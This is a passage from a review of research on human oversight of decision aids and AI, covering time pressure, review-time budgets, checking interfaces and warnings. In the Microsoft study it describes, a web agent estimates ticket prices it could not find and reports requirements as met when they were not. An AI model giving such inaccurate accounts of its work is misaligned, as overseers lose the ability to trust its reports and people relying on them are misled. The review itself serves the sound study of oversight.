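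Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports another pair of experiments, in which people looked for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people without an aid worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but it did not have this effect on people with a highly reliable aid. Participants could see only the part of the image they uncovered with the mouse, so the researchers could track how much they searched. They searched less when hurried and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey interpret the reduced search with the aid as people following its advice without thoroughly checking it.

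The stable performance of people with the aid therefore does not prove that they were overseeing it well, because someone who copied every recommendation without looking would also perform equally well under time pressure. People in these experiments did not copy every recommendation, but they would have done better overall if they had, because the aid alone always outperformed the person and the aid together.

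Time pressure did reduce accuracy when people had a weaker aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in 240 images, with either 5 or 10 seconds for each. For half of the images, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, and the aid did not clearly change the size of this drop. Hurried people showed no sign of relying more on the aid, perhaps because it was of little help. Over both time limits, people were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

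The shorter limit mainly made people miss weapons. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points for bags that contained one and by 4.0 points for bags that did not. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, which counted late answers as "no threat". But people also uncovered less of the harmless bags before clearing them, so they made that decision on less evidence.

Rieger and colleagues do not report separate results for cases where the aid's advice was wrong. The aid overlooked only two weapons per participant, which would have provided little data on omission errors. It wrongly flagged 16 harmless bags per participant, enough to estimate roughly how often people overruled a false warning.

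Older experiments found that time pressure can help. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) varied both the time available and the aid's reliability in a simulated task of spotting targets with a drone. Hurried people depended more on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened performance when it was not, consistent with the arithmetic above. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes how people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried people followed it and did at least as well as it did. In the paper's own experiment, the benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people then needed less help.

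Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might be a way to stop people from under-using highly reliable aids. This could make sense if the only goal is overall accuracy. But if a reviewer's job is to catch the aid's errors, pressing her to follow it more closely defeats the purpose.

### What people fall back on when they are hurried

Swaroop and colleagues expected hurried people to follow more wrong advice because of anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it too little. Adjusting takes effort, and people short of time may stop sooner. The aid's advice can serve as the anchor when it comes first, but people who have already formed their own judgement may rely on that instead.

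Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer spatial reasoning and counting questions alone, then see an AI system's suggestion and give a final answer. They varied the time for each step separately. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. When that time was short, they tended to keep their first answer, which could explain why time pressure sometimes makes people follow an aid less. Less time before the first answer had different effects on different tasks.

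A person who automatically keeps their first answer will reject good suggestions along with bad ones, so keeping it is not the same as checking the advice. Anchoring also doesn't explain all the results of Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. People who answered before seeing the advice agreed with poor advice 36% of the time without timers and 44% with them, so even they seemed to move towards the aid under time pressure, though by less than people who saw the advice at the start. In a group that received advice before answering, after answering or not at all, in random order, agreement with poor advice fell from 50% to 44% with timers.

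Professionals are also susceptible to time pressure, at least to some degree. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology staff, including pathologists and residents, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real model that did well on about half of the images and made many mistakes on the others.

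The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for a common method of DNA sequencing. The experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one that agreed with the AI in 19 of 280 cases in each condition, with and without the countdown. Across both conditions, they made 38 of these changes and 29 from wrong to correct, although the AI brought their estimates closer to the truth on average.

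The equal counts are weak evidence that pressure makes no difference, because there were only 19 cases in each condition. As with the switching figures in Goddard's review, 19 in 280 is also not the share of wrong advice that people accepted. When experts made an error by following the AI, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without the countdown. The estimates varied so much that chance could easily explain this difference, though hurried experts may have made more serious mistakes.

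Rosbach and colleagues also measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert who moves from 40% to 50% after the AI says 60% has gone halfway and scores 0.5. The average score rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant increase. However, the formula also counts movement away from the AI's estimate, so an expert who goes from 40% to 30% in the same case still scores 0.25. Hasty estimates are probably more erratic, which could raise the score without any increase in reliance.

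A second analysis of these experts examined false confirmation, in which an AI's error matches a person's own and strengthens their belief in it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) found that experts who had been wrong on their own aligned more with the AI when its estimate was close to theirs. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this effect, partly because earlier research had found that hurried criminal investigators relied more on what they already believed. Instead, time pressure seemed to weaken it. Hurried experts may have relied on the AI more whether or not it agreed with them. If so, false confirmation would be a smaller part of the problem under time pressure, but the experts would be no better at spotting the AI's errors.

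### Transparency and help on request

If hurried people check less because checking is slow, an aid that shows more of the basis for its advice might help. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice on assigning uninhabited vehicles to missions. With 12 seconds, they were less accurate in deciding when to use the advice and, according to Salatino and colleagues, detected fewer of its errors. Greater transparency improved their decisions but did not remove the harm from time pressure. One likely reason is that people also need time to take in the additional information.

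Time pressure can also change how often people use decision software. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly MIT students, match missiles to missions. They had five minutes and could ask the software for a plan. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of using the software more often were about twice as high in this version (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and the quality of the plans did not change significantly.

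This experiment cannot show whether time pressure makes people miss errors, because the software never made an error that a reviewer would have to stop. Its plans were usually not the best possible, but they always met the hard requirements, such as using the right type of warhead. In interviews afterwards, several participants said they had realised too late that they should have used the software after the new orders, and that they had been under too much pressure to think straight. The participant who did best in the hurried version asked for the software's plan and then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles.

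Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants acted as drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. The researchers report no effect of time pressure on how often participants attacked, but they did not analyse whether participants followed right or wrong recommendations, so we can learn little about reliance from this result. Participants felt slightly less responsible when hurried, averaging 70.8 with 4 seconds and 73.3 with 15 seconds on a scale from −100 to 100. Salatino and colleagues take this as support for the idea that pressure may lead to overreliance, but participants may have felt less responsible simply because they had so little time.

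### Which experiments looked at wrong advice?

Only three of these studies offer a comparison of how people handled wrong advice with more and with less time.

| Experiment | Time allowed | Separate results for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | No timer or 60 seconds recommended | Yes, but wrong and second-best advice count together |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit or 10 seconds | Yes, but no catch rate |
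| Tatasciore and Loft | 25 or 12 seconds | Yes, people detected fewer errors with less time |
| Rieger and Manzey's luggage study | 9 or 4.5 seconds | Main results cover overall performance |
| Rieger and Manzey (letter search) | More or less time | Main results cover overall sensitivity |
| Rieger and colleagues | 10 or 5 seconds | No |
| Rice and colleagues | More or less time | Main results compare reliable and unreliable aids |
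| Tunstall and Rice | More or less time | Main results compare easy and difficult targets |
| Cao and colleagues | Varied before and after the advice | Main results cover suggestions in general |
| Boussemart and colleagues | 5 minutes or a final 90 seconds | No, the aid's plans were always acceptable |
| Salatino and colleagues | 15 or 4 seconds | No |

### Do limits of seconds say anything about office work?

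Experiments that show people one image at a time for a fixed number of seconds give some evidence about the direction of the effect, but very little about its size. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists have to get through a volume of specimens by a deadline, with no countdown on each one. Most office work is similar. A benefits officer with 40 files to finish by Friday can spend half an hour on a difficult one and two minutes on a routine one. She can also skip the checks on some files altogether, which participants in these experiments have less reason to do.

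Very short time limits can also make a proper check impossible. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people with a 10-second limit took about 6.5 seconds on average to clear a harmless bag correctly, so those with a 5-second limit could not have searched for that long. This is relevant to a busy airport checkpoint, but an employee with ten minutes per file can usually choose how much to check.

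The puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues is closer to office work. Applying written rules to a list of symptoms is a bit like checking whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, and participants could divide the 20 minutes as they liked. Those who saw the advice with the puzzle took an average of 76 seconds per puzzle without timers and 41 seconds with them, although the recommended maximum was 60. They seem to have followed more of the poor advice when timed because they chose to hurry, and employees with a quota might do the same.

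The participants in these experiments were new to the task and had all the information on one screen, whereas a real reviewer may know the field, have to look for evidence outside the file and be held responsible for mistakes. None of the experiments can show how many minutes a reviewer needs for a loan application or a medical record, because that depends on the work and on how an organisation allocates its time.

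They also do not show that giving hurried people more time would undo the harm. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's recommendation. But in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who were used to working under time limits did not slow down once the timers were gone.

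## Does giving reviewers more time help, and how much do they need?

Reviewers who have too little time to look at the evidence would probably catch more errors if they had more time. But reviewers tend to find fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before, and they don't always use the time they get. No single number of minutes suits every job, because the time needed depends on how long an error takes to find, how often the aid is wrong and how much harm a missed error does. The best workplace evidence concerns patent examiners, who approve more applications when they have fewer hours for each. Software that speeds up checking can be an alternative to extra time, but it can also make people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

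### Are there enough minutes to go round?

Careful review is impossible if there is more to check than staff can get through. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this as an inequality:

number of outputs × minutes each one needs ≤ reviewer minutes available

Suppose five officers in a benefits office each spend six hours a day checking an aid's recommendations. A proper check takes 15 minutes, so they can just manage the 120 recommendations the aid produces each day. If the office extends the aid to more kinds of claim and the volume rises to 1,200 a day, checking every file properly would take 50 officers. The five officers could check one file in ten properly, or they could spend a minute and a half on each, which would still let the office claim that a person reviews every decision.

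A court in Los Angeles seems to be in a similar position, although its staff check requests from companies rather than the output of a decision aid. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in which the court can rule for the company because the debtor never responded. The court's staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for these rulings a year, and the researchers estimate that they spend about four minutes on each. Research assistants who audited similar cases took an average of 14.1 minutes. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,050 hours, compared with 2,000 hours at four minutes each.

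The court's attorneys are more experienced than the assistants and may need less time, but the audit suggests they miss many problems. Of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company, 4% had defects that should have prevented the ruling. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors the company should have corrected first.

Hiring more reviewers solves the problem only if staffing keeps up with volume. In Naito's model, the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and staffing by a fixed amount, so the workload eventually exceeds what the staff can handle. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth, for instance by limiting how much each person may submit, postpones it much longer. Naito's growth rates are assumptions, and the argument is about institutions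 such as patent offices that have to accept whatever people send them. A hospital's volume depends on its patients, so hiring might keep pace there. In the benefits office, management chose the higher volume and could reverse that decision.

### What does each extra minute find?

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for things, offers a simple estimate of what reviewers lose when they have less time. Suppose a file contains an error, and the reviewer is equally likely to find it in each minute, however long she has already looked. The chance that she has found it after V minutes is then

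s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Koopman published this exponential detection law in 1946, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to checking work drafted by AI. If κ is 5 minutes, the law gives these results:

| Minutes of checking | Share of errors found | Percentage points gained per extra minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 16.5 |
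| 5 | 63% | 10.1 |
| 10 | 86% | 4.7 |
| 15 | 95% | 1.7 |

Reviewers find most of the errors in the first few minutes, so extra time helps a reviewer who has two minutes far more than one who has ten.

In the benefits office, the officers found 95% of errors when they had 15 minutes per file and would find 26% with a minute and a half. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, its errors have risen from six a day to 60, and the number that get through has risen from about 0.3 a day to about 44. Undetected errors have risen about 150-fold, while volume has risen tenfold. But the officers also correct more errors than before, nearly 16 a day compared with fewer than six, so a manager who counts corrections might conclude that the review is working better. Naito similarly argues that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are the ones reviewers catch.

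The law can also help officers decide how to divide scarce time. If they can find errors from the first second, a brief look at every file seems better than checking 120 files for 15 minutes each and ignoring the rest, which would find only 9.5% of all errors. If they first need a minute to open and read each file, both plans find about 9%, while spending four minutes on each of 450 files would find about 17%. Officers who can tell which files are risky should do better still.

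### When does checking stop being worthwhile?

Lijo uses the law to calculate how accurate an aid must be before people should stop checking it. Let q be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the minutes of later work that a missed error causes (not the criterion from signal detection theory), and R the minutes it takes to repair an error that the reviewer finds. Each error the reviewer finds then saves c − R minutes.

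When she begins to check, her chance of finding an error in the first minute is roughly q/κ. That minute therefore saves an average of q(c − R)/κ minutes, and it is worth spending only if it saves more than the one minute it costs. This is true when q is above the threshold

q† = κ/(c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 (a missed error takes ten hours to sort out), the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the aid is wrong less often than that, checking takes more time than it saves. Showing that an aid is this accurate would take about 350 audited cases with no errors.

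Above the threshold, the reviewer finds less with each further minute, and she should stop when the benefit of another minute would not exceed the value of the time it takes. The best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors that get through per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
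| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

In the model, a sensible reviewer uses improvements in the aid to save time. She checks less and catches a smaller share of its errors, so the number that get through stays the same until she stops checking altogether. An organisation that wants fewer errors to get through therefore can't rely on a somewhat better aid.

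Underestimating how often the aid is wrong can lose more time than overestimating it. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%, she checks for 0.8 minutes when she should check for 12.3. She appears to save about 12 minutes per case, but the extra errors leave the organisation 33.5 minutes worse off overall. If she instead believes the aid is wrong ten times as often as it is, the loss is only 7 minutes.

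All this comes from an independent researcher's model and is not evidence about people. Lijo's only experiment used AI reviewers, which checked financial figures in drafts written by another AI. When the reviewers knew the true error rate, they nearly always looked up all nine figures or none, whereas the model predicts that the amount of checking changes gradually. When told that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true rate was 30%, they checked much less than when they knew the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none.

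The model also assumes that a reviewer will find any error if she looks for long enough. People sometimes look straight at the evidence and still miss the problem, as many of the prescribing students did with the drug reference, and more time won't help someone who doesn't know what to look for. The model also leaves out false alarms, but a reviewer with time to spare might start rejecting sound recommendations. Its numbers are useful mainly for showing the direction of an effect and for making an organisation state how serious it thinks a missed error is.

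### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office gives its examiners fewer hours per application as they rise through the pay grades. In artificial intelligence, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade 7 to 23.4 at grade 14. In a simpler field, compound tools, it falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these promotions to study what happens when examiners have less time. It followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

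The same examiners granted more patents after each promotion. Their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or 10.3 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. Overall, the office granted 68% of applications in the data. With fewer hours, examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject applications as obvious, a type of rejection that takes particularly long to justify.

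Senior examiners might grant more patents because they are better at recognising good applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. After promotions that cut examiners' time per application, the patents they granted were less likely to succeed at those offices. This suggests that some of the extra patents were mistakes, although a foreign office's decision is an imperfect measure of who was right.

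Promotion to the top grades also lets examiners sign off their own decisions, so their grant rate might rise because nobody checks them. But grant rates also rose after lower promotions, which reduced examiners' hours without giving them this authority. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, which makes it less likely that senior examiners received better applications. The study is observational, but it compares the same examiners before and after promotion, on a task that takes hours. This makes it a better guide to office work than laboratory experiments that give people only a few seconds.

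The law probably influences which way examiners err. An examiner has to grant a patent unless she can give reasons for rejecting the application, so it succeeds if she runs out of time to find any. A reviewer who must explain every override of a decision aid, but can accept its advice with one click, has a similar reason to accept when she is in a hurry.

It is less certain that more hours would reverse the effect. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 points. This is a projection, and examiners who have worked quickly for years might not go back to searching as they did when they were junior. In 2010, the patent office gave examiners two more hours for each application, which was closer to a direct test of adding time,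 but the main analysis relies on promotions.

### Do slower radiologists miss less?

Evidence from radiology is harder to interpret because difficult scans both take longer to read and lead to more mistakes. In one pilot experiment, five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 when they read faster. The difference is large, but five people are too few to estimate its size among radiologists generally.

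*Computed tomographic colonography*, a much larger study, used records of 4,862 bowel scans. To avoid comparing easy scans with hard ones, it measured how long each radiologist spent on scans they judged normal, which was 30.5 minutes on average. Radiologists who took longer over these scans found more polyps overall, but each 16% increase in time went with only a 1% increase in the detection rate. The share of reported polyps that turned out to be real was not clearly linked to time, so the slower readers do not seem to have found more simply by reporting anything suspicious. They may also have been more careful, in which case giving faster readers more time might achieve little.

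Other studies find no link, or the opposite one. In a comparison described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT examinations with discrepancies in their reports and 25.0 minutes on control examinations. In a study described in Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, errors were associated with longer reading times and busier shifts. Complicated scans probably took longer and produced more errors, and busy shifts probably made mistakes more likely, although the headline presents the errors as the cause. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin warn that many papers on the subject cover only a few radiologists and a limited number of scans.

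### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Some organisations give reviewers so little time that they cannot be checking anything. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, a large American health insurer. An algorithm flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and a company doctor then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

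Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect to describe the process as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. The Hospitalist reports that two members later sued the company over the system and that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. According to former employees, the doctors also did not see patients' records, so even an hour per claim would have left them without the evidence they needed.

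Nobody has published how many of the denials were wrong, so we can't calculate a catch rate from this case. It does help explain why a company might choose not to pay for review. In Lijo's formula, c is the whole cost of a missed error, including what other people bear, but a company may count only its own share. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal. If each appeal took an hour of staff time, a wrong denial would take up three minutes on average, while searching for the error would take five. With these invented times, checking would take the company more staff time than it saved, however often the algorithm was wrong. Patients bear most of the cost. One of them, himself a doctor, contested a $350 bill for a blood test until an outside reviewer decided, seven months after the test, that it had been necessary.

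None of these workplace studies assigned review time at random. A stronger test would give randomly chosen reviewers protected time and plant errors in everyone's cases. Researchers could then compare the two groups' catch rates and false alarm rates, and record how much of the extra time reviewers spent checking.

### Why might reviewers leave time unused?

Reviewers may not use all the time they are given. Worledge and colleagues tested an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court with 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. The reported averages imply that students without the assistant spent about 49 seconds on each of seven legal requirements, or a little under six minutes per case. They still made mistakes on every requirement. For example, they were right about the date of the last payment, which determines whether the company sued in time, in 78% of cases.

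People may stop checking because they think they have done enough, or skip a check despite having doubts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Microsoft, ran three small studies of how people check an AI agent that carries out tasks on the web. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised the agent. One asked it to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, and noticed that it wasn't using the official website. The employee said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust the agent anyway.

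Workplace targets can have the same effect. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, and the Patent Office checks examiners' output against a quota every two weeks. If an employer adds five minutes to the official time per case but still praises whoever clears the most, staff will probably use the extra minutes to clear more cases. People may also keep to a familiar pace, as participants in one of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments did after the timers were removed. For extra time to help, reviewers need a reason to use it and a specific task, such as opening two named documents before accepting a recommendation.

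### Adding minutes or making checks easier

In the detection law, the share of errors caught depends only on the ratio of checking time to κ, the time it takes to find an error, so halving κ helps as much as doubling the checking time. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, a five-minute check finds 86% of errors instead of 63%. The organisation needs no more staff, which matters if it has far more cases than reviewers. But if a manager then halves the time per case, the catch rate goes back to 63%.

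The court assistant is meant to make checks easier. A language model reads the filings, which average about 55 pages, and recommends whether to find each requirement satisfied. It quotes the passages behind each recommendation, and the user can click through to the highlighted page of the original document. Separate software confirms that each quotation appears in the files.

Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster per requirement and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The gains were largest on requirements that involve searching many pages for a fact. When students checked the date of the last payment, for example, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% and time fell by 34%. Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid cases. On most requirements, there were too few defective cases to tell whether students caught more defects. The clearest sign that they did came from requests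 for more money than the original complaint had asked for, where students rejected 94% of the 18 defective requests with the assistant and 61% without it.

These gains come from quotations and recommendations together. No group saw the quotations alone, so it is unclear how much the easier checking contributed. Students could have improved just by following the assistant's recommendations, which were more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. Students caught most of the assistant's errors but also accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

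More time may also have helped the unaided students. They rejected 8 of the 11 cases with the most serious defects, whereas the court rejected none of the six such cases in a sample of 92 requests. But the students also had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and no backlog, so the extra time can't account for the whole difference.

Everyone in the Microsoft studies judged the work of the same agent, so the effect of easier checking can be separated from the effect of better advice. In the first study, the standard display listed every step the agent took, with screenshots, and participants found it long and repetitive. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a ticket price that it could not find, and only three of the six participants noticed.

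The second study tried three shorter displays. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of its wrong answers. They often missed errors because they found the overall process reasonable and did not look at how the agent had carried out each step. With a list of requirements and assumptions, they recognised 65% but took longer. Each display was used on different tasks, so the displays may not account for all of this gap.

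The final study tested an improved version of the list, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots, against the standard display. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. When people caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy differed only because they rejected two correct answers with the old one.

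People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6. With so few participants, these differences are all imprecise, and even the gain in speed might be due to chance. But false confidence could do harm outside the laboratory if it makes people less likely to ask a colleague or look again.

The court assistant may have done better partly because its quotations came from the filings, which contained almost everything a student needed. In the Microsoft study, the researchers wrote the list of requirements from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. The links made it quicker to see what the agent had looked at, but they couldn't show a better website that it had never visited. Several participants checked what was easy to check, such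 as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

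## Does training help people catch errors?

Training reduces some errors, but there is little evidence that it makes people reliably good at catching them. In several experiments, people followed wrong advice less often after a warning that the aid could fail or an explanation of why people over-rely on it. In others, a warning led to more checking but no better decisions, or made no clear difference. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They still seem to be right if "prevent" means eliminate, but an older experiment on cockpit automation already suggested that training can help.

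Whether training helps people catch errors depends largely on what it consists of. It can be a sentence on a screen, a 20-hour course, practice with an aid that fails, or being shown the correct answer after every decision. A convincing test of any of these needs a comparison group that did not receive it, separate results for right and wrong advice, and a second measurement some weeks later, but hardly any study has all three.

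### Telling people that the aid makes mistakes

After her experiment with the simulated cockpit, Skitka tested whether better instructions would reduce the errors. This time 144 students flew four simulated flights, working alone or in pairs (which made no difference). As before, the monitor failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, and the students knew that it could be wrong. The experimenter told one group only that they could check the monitor's instructions, and told a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, and the experimenter explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and told them how to avoid both.

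Students who were told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, or 64%. Those who were told they had to check followed 55%, and those who were taught about automation bias followed 43%. Only the last group differed significantly from the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect. Telling students to check therefore did little, but teaching them about automation bias seems to have helped.

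The training did not help with omission errors. Students missed about 31% of the unannounced events whatever they had been told beforehand, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same contrast in the published version of the study. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check at a specific moment. When the monitor stays silent, they have to keep looking at the gauges without a prompt while also steering with a joystick, and knowing about omission errors does not make that easier.

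Skitka does not report how often the trained students ignored correct instructions, so they may have become better at spotting wrong instructions or only less willing to follow any. Checking also took time, and a gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so a student who checked too slowly would have missed a real event.

Three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) allow a better estimate of false alarms. Participants played clinicians who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI system labelled 60 of the pictures "positive" or "negative", and participants then gave their own answer. Ten of the labels were wrong, always on pictures with the same narrow majority, such as 60% light cells. Participants then classified 25 more pictures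 without the system, which showed whether they now made the same mistake themselves.

In one experiment with 175 students, some read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In another, only some of the 198 people recruited online read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The last experiment repeated this comparison with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but had no AI system.

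Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who misclassified a correctly labelled picture had rejected correct advice. People rarely did this on easy pictures, so the table shows how often they did it on pictures where the other colour had an equally narrow majority.

| What participants read | Followed a wrong label | Rejected a correct label on a similar picture | Made the system's mistake after it was switched off |
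|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| No warning (second experiment) | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| General warning (second experiment) | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| No warning (third experiment) | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| General warning (third experiment) | 32% | 5% | 15% |

In the first two experiments, people who read about errors followed far fewer wrong labels and rejected correct ones hardly more often. They seem to have been better at telling wrong labels from correct ones, not just more willing to reject advice. Estimated from group averages, d′, a measure of this ability, rose from about 2.2 to 2.6 among the students who read "20% wrong" and from 2.1 to 2.5 among the people who read the general warning. These figures are rough because a proper calculation would use each person's own rates.

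But the general warning from the second experiment made no significant difference in the third while people were using the system. In the two experiments combined, people followed about 24% of the wrong labels with the warning and 32% without it. These combined figures are probably a better guide to the warning's effect than the second experiment alone.

The group without an AI system misclassified only 4% of the pictures that the system got wrong. Warned participants misclassified 32% of them, so the warning fell far short of undoing the harm. Participants with the system also did worse overall, misclassifying about 6% of the 60 pictures, compared with 3% for those who worked alone. On this task, which people could do well by themselves, removing the system would have helped far more than the warning did.

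Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people from adopting the system's mistake. Once the system was off, unwarned participants differed significantly from those who had never used it, but warned participants did not. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence that the warning helped.

### Is "20% wrong" a better warning than "80% correct"?

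"20% wrong" and "80% correct" give the same information, but people may react more strongly to the statement that mentions errors. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers and policymakers emphasise the risk of error, because the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no information and the "80% correct" group did not. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the "20% wrong" group was clearly better than the group with no information only in the second half of the pictures with AI labels.

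Earlier research is divided too. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Lacson and colleagues (2005) in which the wording affected how people used a diagnostic aid, and work by Kim and Song in which it did not. An organisation loses nothing by stating the error rate, but the wording alone is unlikely to help much.

The students' beliefs about the system's accuracy do not explain the results very well. Those who had read nothing about accuracy estimated afterwards that 22% of the labels were wrong, close to the true 17%, but they still followed more wrong labels than the other groups. Even with a good estimate of the error rate, a reviewer has to work out which labels are wrong. Students who had read "80% correct" gave the highest estimate, 35%.

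### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

A warning can make people check more without improving their decisions. In the 2023 experiment *Check the box!*, 93 people, mostly students, played personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants. A dashboard rated the applicants, and its ratings for each job contained three planted errors. It overrated two people who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

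Before they started, some participants read that the system was prone to errors. Others read that they were responsible for the decision and would have to justify it. A control group received only basic instructions.

For the first job, participants who saw the error warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, they spent an average of 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group. Most other measures of checking did not differ clearly. For the first job, warned participants averaged less time on the main profile pages (121 seconds, compared with 234), but the overall difference in time was not significant.

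The extra checking did not lead to better choices. On average, warned participants picked 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. Neither difference was significant. There was little room for improvement, since the control group already averaged more than four out of five. The score also combines catches and false alarms, so a participant who spotted an overrated applicant but wrongly dropped a suitable one could score the same as someone who noticed nothing.

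Warned participants were nevertheless more satisfied with their decisions (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the control group). Asking them whether the warning had worked would therefore have produced a misleading answer.

The reminder of responsibility had less effect. People who read it reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the control group or choose better applicants. Stronger accountability might have a different effect, because these participants never had to justify their choices and probably had little to lose.

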